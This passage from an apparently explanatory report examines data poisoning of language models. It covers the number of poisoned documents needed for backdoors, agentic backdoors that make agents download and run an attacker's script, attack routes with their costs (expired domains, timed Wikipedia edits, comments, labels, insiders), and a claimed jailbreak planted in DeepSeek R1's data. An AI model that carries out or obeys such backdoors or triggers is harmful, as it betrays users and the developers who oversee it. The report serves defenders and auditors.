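$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

According to this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about three more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

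Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results. The success rate of a backdoor that switched the model's answers to German passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and on the order of the data. Raising the learning rate cut the number from 90 to 20 in one series of GPT-3.5 runs. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on enough clean ones, the backdoor almost disappeared.

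*SilentCall* (2026) reports a much higher threshold for AI agents, which are models that can operate software. It describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B with a backdoor that makes the agent issue a hidden command to one of its tools, and it counts the backdoor as installed when the attack success rate reaches 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when almost half of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, and near that boundary it depended on the random seed. This agrees with Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but 250 is clearly not a universal constant.

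### Why clean data may fail to dilute poison

The spam filter from the first section shows how a few examples can keep their effect in a growing dataset. Suppose an attacker adds ten mails labelled "legitimate", all containing a word that no clean mail contains. With 100 clean mails in each class and add-one smoothing, the word's likelihood ratio in favour of "legitimate" is

$$\frac{(10+1)/(110+2)}{(0+1)/(100+2)} \approx 10$$

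With 10,000 clean mails in each class, the ratio is about 11. The clean mails contain no evidence about this word, so adding more of them cannot offset the ten poisoned ones.

The word "invoice" occurs in 2% of the clean mail. With 100 clean mails in each class, the same ten poisoned mails produce a ratio of 3.9 for it. With 10,000 in each class, "invoice" occurs in 200 legitimate and 200 spam mails, so ten more raise the ratio to only 1.05.

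| Word in the ten poisoned mails | Ratio with 100 clean mails per class | Ratio with 10,000 clean mails per class |
|---|---|---|
| A word absent from clean mail | 10 | 11 |
| A word in 2% of clean mail | 3.9 | 1.05 |

So dilution works in this filter when the clean data contain the same word. Backdoor triggers are usually rare in ordinary text, so they belong in the first row of the table.

This intuition does not prove anything about neural networks. The filter stores a separate count for each word, whereas a network uses the same parameters for many words, so training on unrelated text can still weaken a network's backdoor. The filter also has no threshold, since one poisoned email gives the new word a ratio of about 2 and each further email raises it a little. In the pretraining experiments, by contrast, 100 poisoned documents failed to produce a working backdoor.

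Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used the number sequences from research on subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. When they trained a student model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists made for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

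Longer training does not explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture still produced no German. When Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

The proposed explanation comes from ridge regression, a simple statistical method that penalises large weights. In a toy example with two weights, the strength of the German habit is $3a + b$, where $3a$ is the contribution of the number task and $b$ that of the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so the two contributions must total 1. The smallest weights that achieve this are $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, so most of the habit's strength comes from the task. An ordinary question from Michael contains only the name and gets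 a strength of 0.1. Adding clean lists, which contain the task without the name and must total 0, forces $a$ to 0 and $b$ to 1, so the name alone is then enough to trigger the habit.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a small image classifier. Training it on 500 mislabelled digits, each with a white patch, made it misread other patched digits as sevens 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%. The added data had to resemble the poison in task and format, and unrelated instruction data weakened the effect in the language model experiments. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still needed. Because clean data can strengthen the effect, a tester who trains a model on only the suspicious part of a dataset could see no effect and wrongly pass the dataset.

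### When the percentage does matter

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything does depend on the share of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of models, one on clean data and one with a share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted text, and measured how much worse the second model predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law:

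$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $C$ and $a$ are constants for a given model and stage of training. A simple argument would make $a$ equal to 2. The gradient of the clean loss is zero at its minimum, so if a small amount of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the clean loss rises in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The same amount of poison in ten times as much clean data would then raise the clean loss by a hundredth as much.

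Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. They show that rare examples with a very large influence could produce such exponents, although applying this explanation to real language models requires further assumptions. Whether or not the explanation holds, the damage depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, so adding clean data helps protect against an attacker who wants to ruin the whole model.

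False information falls between general damage and a backdoor, since it affects one subject and needs no trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, replaced 0.001% of training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on standard medical benchmarks. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. If they all concern one vaccine, they may be a large share of the dataset's text about that vaccine. By analogy with the spam filter, the amount of clean text on the same subject is probably a better guide to the risk than the size of the whole dataset.

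### Larger models and more complicated behaviour

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al., 2024) reports fine-tuning 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and concludes that larger models are easier to poison. Earlier evidence was mixed. In one experiment that the paper describes, poisoning made a model with 770 million parameters misjudge negative reviews as positive 40% of the time, compared with almost 100% for models with 3 billion and 11 billion. In a second experiment, which tried to make the same models generally less useful, the largest was the least affected.

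Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, which takes less compute than poisoning pretraining and serves as a substitute for it. Souly and colleagues regard the two sets of results as compatible. If a larger model learns more from each example, that could offset any weakening of the poison's effect by the additional clean data.

The number 250 comes from a very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the target was gibberish and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the most advanced models, so the experiment doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach those models a complex way of leaking data. Souly and colleagues themselves list agentic backdoors, and whether complicated behaviour needs more examples, as future work.

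Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied that question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to train them as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One type of trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that could appear in a user's own request.

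When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the finished agents ran the script on the following shares of test prompts with that trigger:

| Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% |

All three sizes trained on the same amount of text, so a larger dataset cannot explain the trend. But the rates look high because they count the best of 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a success rate of 8% per attempt would produce the last figure. The largest model reached only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

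At 0.1%, the poison amounted to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts in single runs, and the largest model's success rate was still above zero at 0.0005% of the data, or 500,000 tokens. That is close to the amount that reliably produced gibberish, but a rate above zero is a much weaker result. More complicated behaviour probably needs more poison, though nobody has measured how the amount grows with complexity.

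### What survives later training

Poisoned pretraining data affects users only if its effects survive fine-tuning and preference training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models of up to 7 billion parameters, each pretrained on 100 billion tokens. They tried four kinds of poisoning at 0.1% of the tokens, then trained the models on clean data to be helpful and harmless.

Three of the four effects survived. A trigger could still make the models produce gibberish, in some cases for every prompt. Another trigger, which worked better on larger models, made them repeat the text they had been given, which could expose private instructions. The third effect needed no trigger and biased the models' answers to particular comparisons, such as which of two brands makes better printers.

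The fourth attack was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, but ordinary safety training removed that effect. The trigger still changed the output, often into incoherent text, but a safety classifier found no consistent increase in harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence that stronger models would resist the attack.

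They then reduced the amount of poison for the gibberish attack, their most effective. The attack clearly survived when poison made up 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack worked with about 420,000 poisoned tokens and failed with about 168,000 (100 documents). Measured in tokens, the two results are fairly close, although one was reported as a percentage and the other as a number of documents.

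Souly and colleagues' own backdoors weakened more with further training. After training on 100 or more examples of German questions with English answers, the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo worked less than 30% of the time. Similar training cut the success rate in Pythia almost to zero. These examples targeted the behaviour that the attacker had planted, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor could target it only by luck. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

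### What a random sample can find

Suppose a dataset has $N$ documents, of which $k$ are poisoned, and a tester inspects $n$ documents chosen at random. One random document is clean with probability $1 - k/N$, and all $n$ are clean with probability $(1 - k/N)^n$. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned document is therefore

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}$$

The formula is approximate because a tester would not inspect the same document twice, but this makes little difference when the sample is a small part of the dataset.

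At an assumed average of 1,000 tokens per document, the dataset of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents. If 250 of them are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. For a 95% chance, the tester needs to sample about 3.1 million documents, which would take about 52,000 hours to read at one minute each.

Under the older assumption, sampling looked much more useful. If an attacker must poison 0.1% of the documents, a random sample of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, however large the dataset is. The table below compares the two assumptions, again with 1,000 tokens per document. The first two rows match the standard datasets of Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models. The third row uses the 11 trillion tokens that a model with 520 billion parameters may need.

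| Documents in the dataset | Sample for a 95% chance if 0.1% are poisoned | Sample for a 95% chance if 250 are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 3,000 | 140,000 |
| 260 million | 3,000 | 3.1 million |
| 11 billion | 3,000 | 130 million |

To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 250 poisoned documents, a random sample must cover about 1.2% of the dataset, however large the dataset is. If a random sample of 10,000 documents contains no poisoned ones, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the poisoned share is at most about 0.03%. A dataset of 260 million documents could still contain up to 78,000 poisoned ones, over 300 times as many as the gibberish attack needed.

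These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned document. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, the sample has to be twice as large. A page that turns into random symbols is easy to notice, although web text also contains plenty of harmless gibberish. Some of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents look like routine technical notes, and a reviewer could easily read one without suspecting anything.

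Sampling is more useful for a small dataset, or for a small part of a large one. If a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples contains 50 poisoned ones, a sample of about 6,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and two people could read that many in a few weeks. In a large dataset, a tester who suspects one source can sample from it alone. If all 250 poisoned documents are among a million from one website, a sample of 12,000 of those is enough for the same 95% chance.

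### What a filter would have to catch

An automatic filter can check every document, so detection doesn't depend on whether a random sample includes a poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor and that a filter catches 99.9% of them. The attacker then has to place 250,000 documents in the data for 250 to get through. At 1,150 tokens each, that is about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the dataset. If the filter catches 99%, the attacker needs only 25,000 documents.

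Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680 tokens per document, which raises the first figure to 420 million tokens, still a tiny share. The number 250 is a larger source of uncertainty, because Banerjee and Aarne apply it to a model almost 400 times the size of the largest one tested.

The same division applies to any stage that loses some of the attacker's documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training dataset. An attacker who wants 250 such comments in the data would have to post on about 190,000 pages.

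Forcing the attacker to use more documents also makes sampling practical again. In a collection of 260 million documents, 250,000 poisoned ones are about 0.1%, so a random sample of about 3,100 documents has a 95% chance of including one. The tester has to take that sample before the filter runs, or inspect what the filter removed. After filtering, 250 poisoned documents are left, and the tester again needs a sample of 3.1 million.

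All of this assumes that the filter has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each poisoned document. But documents from one attacker often resemble each other, so a filter that misses one may miss them all. For example, a filter might be tested on a thousand kinds of poison, with equal numbers of each, and catch every document of 999 kinds and none of the last. Its measured detection rate would be 99.9%, but an attacker who used the last kind would need only 250 documents.

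Resemblance between poisoned documents can also help the defender. If the attacker picks one of the thousand kinds at random, the filter removes all the poisoned documents in 999 cases out of 1,000. Once a reviewer has found one poisoned document, a search for similar ones may turn up the rest. The outcome then depends on whether the attacker can find out what the filter misses, which is one reason Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping filters confidential.

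Their calculation also assumes that the filter never removes a clean document, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If a filter wrongly flags just 0.1% of clean documents, it flags 260,000 in a dataset of 260 million. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one in every thousand flagged documents would be poisoned.

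## How poisoned data gets into a training set

Someone can change a training example at each step between its publication and its use in training. For example, a blogger publishes a photograph of a dog with a caption, and a crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, records the address. A dataset maintainer adds the address and caption to a list, a developer downloads the image, and a filter accepts or rejects it. A paid worker may label it again, and an engineer copies it to the storage from which the training program reads. Depending on the change, the access needed ranges from a free website account to an engineer's password.

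### Web pages and comments

Anyone can publish a web page, but they can't be sure that a crawler will copy it or that a developer's filters will keep it. Comment sections let an attacker write on other people's pages, which crawlers may already visit. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. The study also examined automatically placed advertisements and found that they were not a workable route. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, and only some kinds of poison survived that step.

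A web page has an address, a crawl date and a domain registration. A comment usually also has an account name and a timestamp, but a developer who keeps only the cleaned text loses the account name and timestamp.

### Images that change after a maintainer lists them

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could gain that ability. It starts with large image collections, whose maintainers often publish only a list of web addresses and captions because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. One such list, LAION-5B, covers five billion images, which would fill several hundred terabytes.

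Every developer who uses the list has to fetch the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the maintainer did. Whoever controls a site by then decides what the developer receives. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address. An attacker can take over a site's address without breaking into anything, because owners rent domain names for a limited period and anyone can buy a name when its owner stops paying.

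In 2022 Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets. The table shows six of the datasets, and its last two columns give minimum estimates.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
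| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

The $1,000 figures are approximate. Across all ten datasets, the study's table gives a range of 0.01% to 0.61%, while its text gives 0.02% to 0.79%. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Even new datasets are exposed, as COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect and some of its domains had expired before the maintainers released the list.

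An old list matters only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with "not found". They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

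The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target images, they replaced 1,000 pictures in the dataset, or 0.00025% of it, but left the captions alone because a domain's owner can't change them. The model they trained on this copy misclassified six of the ten target images as the class they had chosen. In a second test with ten harmless images, the same method made a safety filter flag nine as unsafe.

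Someone who buys a domain for this purpose leaves a new purchase date in the registration record, and the images no longer match the originals. Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions 3M for domains with both signs and found one, but its new owner was serving advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M either, though they checked only a few thousand of its domains. A changed image is weak evidence by itself, because about 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably by August 2022, nine months after its release.

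### Edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site and publishes complete snapshots instead, twice a month for the English edition. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained at the moment of copying. The copying follows a regular order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict the moment for most articles to within about half an hour. In an attack the researchers call frontrunning, someone inserts false text shortly before that moment, and it stays in the snapshot after editors have corrected the live article.

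They estimated its success from 18 months of past edits, without changing any articles. A malicious edit fails if it is made after the article is copied, or so early that an editor undoes it before then. They estimated that an attacker who timed edits to best balance these two risks could poison 6.5% of English articles. The figure for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Limits on the number of edits and bans on accounts would keep a real attacker well below these rates. An attacker targeting a single article may have better odds than the estimate, which allows only one attempt per article.

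Wikipedia edits leave a much better trace than a purchased domain. The edit history records the time and the account or network address behind each edit, including edits that were later undone, so a tester can check whether a snapshot contains text that editors removed soon afterwards.

### The proposed defences and who adopted them

Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence against split-view poisoning in which dataset maintainers publish a cryptographic hash for every image. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The developer's download program computes the hash of each downloaded image and discards the image if its hash doesn't match the published one.

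The main drawback of checking images against their original hashes is that it also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard more than 60% of the available images. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it.

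Maintainers adopted the proposal in part. By the time the study appeared at a security conference in 2024, the maintainers of six datasets had published image hashes: both Conceptual Captions sets, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But LAION-400M's maintainers left the check optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes. Hashes also help only if somebody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of faces, already had hashes, but most of the popular programs for downloading these collections didn't check the hashes.

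For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order over a full day. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so only about 10% of malicious edits (2.5 / 24) would be in place when their articles were copied, provided the attacker doesn't keep restoring them. The alternative is to hold back each snapshot and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Both defences are weaker for rarely read articles and small language editions, and neither stops an edit that looks correct to a human editor. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the 2024 version of the study reports no change to the snapshots.

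The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets that lack standard integrity protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked it. The reviewers have a point about novelty, but a security tester cares more about whether the protection is in use.

Neither defence is easy to apply to Common Crawl, which has no trusted earlier copy of each page to compare against and no editors who undo bad changes. One suggestion is to accept a caption and image only if they appear together on many websites, which would force an attacker to control more sites.

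### Code, labels and feedback

Anyone with a free account on a hosting site such as GitHub can publish code, and some models that write code, including StarCoder2, learn from files in public repositories. The version history usually shows which account added a file and when, unless the owner deletes the repository after the model's developer has copied it.

Labels come from people the developer often never meets. A worker on a labelling platform, or at a company that sells labelled data, can give false answers without changing the images or text. Developers often ask several workers about the same item and take the majority answer. If an attacker controls 10% of the accounts and the platform assigns items at random, the attacker decides 10% of the labels when each item gets one worker. When each item gets three, the attacker must control at least two of the three accounts, which happens for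 about 2.8% of items. Developers can check which accounts keep disagreeing with the others only if they store the individual answers as well as the final label.

An attacker needs even less access to poison training data through user feedback. Anyone with an account on a mail service can mark spam as legitimate, and if the filter retrains every night, that label enters the training data within a day. Ratings of a chatbot's answers work the same way when the developer trains on them. With a log of who gave each rating, the developer could see that a hundred new accounts had all approved the same kind of answer. But developers may delete those identities to protect users' privacy, which also removes the evidence of an attack.

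### Generated data and insiders

When one model writes training data for another, an attacker can poison the data by altering the first model, its instructions or the documents it works from. The person who trains the second model may see only the output, which may look harmless, as the number sequences in subliminal learning do. The place to look for signs of tampering is therefore the record of how the output was generated.

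An insider with write access to the training storage can add, change or delete any of the data. Filters won't catch changes made after filtering. Access logs and an earlier copy of the dataset should both reveal these changes, unless the insider can alter those too. Carlini and colleagues leave this case out because they assume that maintainers and download tools are trustworthy. Banerjee and Aarne list insiders among the main threats and recommend tamper-proof logs.

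An outsider who steals an employee's password gains that employee's access. In a fictional scenario that Banerjee and Aarne describe, intruders use an engineer's account to study a company's data filters. They then publish code that will pass those filters and wait for the company's own crawler to collect it. Because the crawler brings the code in, the company's storage would show no unauthorised change.

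### Training or live retrieval

Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add the pages they find to the prompt. If one of those pages is false, the chatbot may repeat the falsehood even though the model's parameters have not changed. Press reports often call this "poisoned training data", the same term they use when a model has learned a falsehood in training. An operator can block a website that supplies false search results the same day, but to correct a falsehood learned in training, the developer has to train the model further or retrain it from scratch.

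Timing often shows whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training or found it by searching the web. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it in less than 24 hours. Developers take months to train and release a large model, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching, even though the post's title refers to training data.

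### Tay and DeepSeek R1

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. Users did attack Tay, but no one has shown that they poisoned its parameters, although writers often cite it as the first famous case of data poisoning through user feedback. Tay posted some of the worst messages because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft didn't publish enough about the system to show how much of the rest came from training.

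The best-known claim that a modern language model was poisoned concerns DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025. In July 2024, a group of AI enthusiasts had discussed planting text online for future models to learn from. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that a short request mentioning Pliny's work made R1 drop its safety restrictions without a live internet connection. Pliny maintains a public GitHub repository of texts that make more than 25 models do the same, and the paper concludes that R1 had trained on this repository.

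If the search tool really was off, R1 can't have retrieved the planted text from the web. But the post includes no record of what R1 was trained on and no control test. R1 could have learned about Pliny from news stories and forum posts in its training data rather than from the repository. It might also have obeyed a similar request that named an invented person, which would mean the planted text played no part. Trying that request would have taken a minute. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless present the case as a successful backdoor, citing only this post. The claim is plausible, but nobody has shown that the training data caused the behaviour.

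Pliny made a similar claim about another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max. His own account, quoted by The Stack, describes live retrieval, in which the model's search tool fetched text that he had put online months earlier.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Riddle Russia reports that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign online interference, documented people systematically inserting links to these sites into Wikipedia articles. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suspects that the network publishes for chatbots more than for people, and calls this "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*,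 the researchers who coined the term say only that this may be the network's intent.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza (2025) ran the story under a headline about training data, but the NewsGuard statement it quoted refers to chatbots' "retrieved data".

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) referred to Pravda sites, mostly while calling the claim unverified or disputed. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, and for counting answers that repeated a claim to debunk it.

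Nearly all the Pravda references came in answers to very specific questions that reputable media hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to these "data voids" rather than to deliberate manipulation. But an attacker who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to fill those voids, so the pattern doesn't rule out intent, and the researchers accept that some voids may be artificial. All four chatbots could search the web, and a link in an answer suggests that the chatbot retrieved the page, so the experiment reveals little about what the models had learned in training.

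*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked at training data more directly. It found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Developers use this archive for training data, although each of them filters it differently. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned the material, because the most suitable open model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a training cutoff of December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

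That model did complete a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word from its opening sentence. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. This is good evidence that the model trained on the text, but not that anyone planted it for models to train on. DFRLab failed to get the model to reproduce any articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the operation's pages. Models memorise only a small part of their training data, so this failure doesn't prove that the pages were missing from it.

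Web design can also accidentally keep text out of a training set. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, show their text only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, so it archived these pages as empty. It did capture the network's plain press releases, and Llama could reproduce one of them almost verbatim.

DFRLab's evidence supports the claim that propaganda is in the archive and that one older model memorised a few pieces of it. This is narrower than DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised". In the laboratory, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, but they all taught the same response to the same trigger, so that number can't be compared with a count of 40,000 varied news articles.

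### Nightshade and Poison Fountain

Some people poison data as a protest. Artists use Nightshade, a program from the University of Chicago, to alter their pictures almost invisibly before posting them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the changes as making the pictures harder for AI systems to learn from. Nightshade's developers showed in the laboratory that an image generator trained on such pictures can draw the wrong thing for a chosen word, but no public evidence links a fault in a commercial image generator to Nightshade.

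Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to a stream of faulty code so that AI crawlers will collect it. Futurism reported that the project's organisers want to damage AI systems, which they consider a threat to humanity, and that an anonymous source said the organisers work for large American AI companies. Other activists run tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) mentions software that packages poisoned code as repositories and uploads them to GitHub. In online discussions of these tools, the study found 11 threads in which people claimed that the output gets past training-data filters and 16 in which they expected the filters to remove it.

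Even output that passes the filters may do little harm. Halder and colleagues found that general damage depends on the share of corrupted text, so these campaigns would have to produce an enormous amount of it to harm a large model. Futurism noted that nobody knew how many sites would take part or whether AI companies could easily remove the material. TechRadar describes specialised systems in hospitals and banks as easier targets, since their developers often use narrower datasets and check them less.

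### Access required for each route

| Route | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| New web page | A website |
| Comment on an existing page | The ability to post there, sometimes with an account |
| Expired domain | Enough money to buy the name, often very little |
| Wikipedia article | The ability to edit, and good timing if editors watch the article |
| Public code | A free account on a hosting site |
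| Labels | A job with the labelling company, or accounts on its platform |
| User feedback | One or more user accounts |
| Data from another model | Control over that model, its instructions or its source documents |
| Stored training data | An engineer's write access, or a stolen password |

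## Testing where a dataset came from and whether it was changed

A tester can learn a good deal about a dataset before reading any of it by checking where each part came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends recording the origin of all data, hashing every dataset and signing every revision. A tester has to find out whether an organisation does these things and whether they work. Much as in a financial audit, the tester picks some entries, asks for the paperwork and notes where there isn't any.

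### Tracing records in both directions

The tester starts by listing every source that feeds the dataset and every step that changes it, such as downloading, removing duplicates, filtering, labelling and converting files. For each step, the list should give the program and its version, the person in charge, and the number of records that went in and came out. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool for scientific datasets that records much of this automatically. It stores files with their hashes, processing steps with their inputs and outputs, and the people or systems responsible.

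Comparing document counts can expose a problem. Suppose a crawl delivers 1,000,000 documents, a program removes 180,000 duplicates and a filter removes another 70,000. The training storage should then hold 750,000 documents. If it holds 750,250, 250 documents got in some other way. An engineer may have run a script twice, but somebody should be able to explain the extra documents.

The count would still balance if an attacker deleted one clean document for every document added, so the tester also traces individual records. In a backward trace, the tester picks records at random from the final training set and follows each one, step by step, to the web page, email or photograph it came from. Only a backward trace can find a document that an intruder inserted after filtering, because that document has no origin from which a forward trace could start. In a forward trace, the tester picks records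 at the origin and finds out what happened to them. This is the only way to find deleted records by tracing. If someone removed every night-time photograph of a stop sign, the remaining photographs would all still trace back to their origins.

Manual tracing is slow, and a random sample can easily miss a small number of added documents, just as it can when testers read documents for poison. If a tester traces a random 300 of the 750,250 documents back to their sources, the chance of including any of the extra 250 is only about 10%. If every document keeps its identifier throughout the pipeline, a script can match all of them against the source lists. The tester can then trace only a few hundred by hand, and should choose them rather than let the supplier do so.

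Processing can make data impossible to trace to its source. Pretraining programs often join short documents into long sequences of tokens, and an investigator can trace a sequence back to those documents only if the program kept an index. The NSA and its partners recommend saving the result of every lasting change to an item, such as cropping a picture, as a new entry and documenting the change. If the original web page has changed or its domain has expired, the investigator can trace the data only as far as the oldest saved copy.

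### The state of the paperwork

How well a tester can trace a dataset's origin and changes depends on its documentation, and public datasets often have very little. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced 1,858 text datasets used for fine-tuning and compared the licences they found with those listed on three popular sites.

| Site | Datasets with no licence listed | Datasets with too permissive a licence category |
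|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% |

The last column includes restricted datasets for which the site listed no licence. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues searched by hand and found licences for all but 30% of datasets, so much of the missing information did exist. Where Hugging Face listed a licence, its category matched the one they found for only 260 of 569 datasets. They suspect that people often copied the licence of the accompanying code instead of the dataset's own. Volunteers went through about 500 academic papers to find the original sources of the text.

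A dataset's licence is one of the few facts about it with legal consequences, though it doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the data. If people get the licence wrong this often, records of who edited the data are unlikely to be more accurate.

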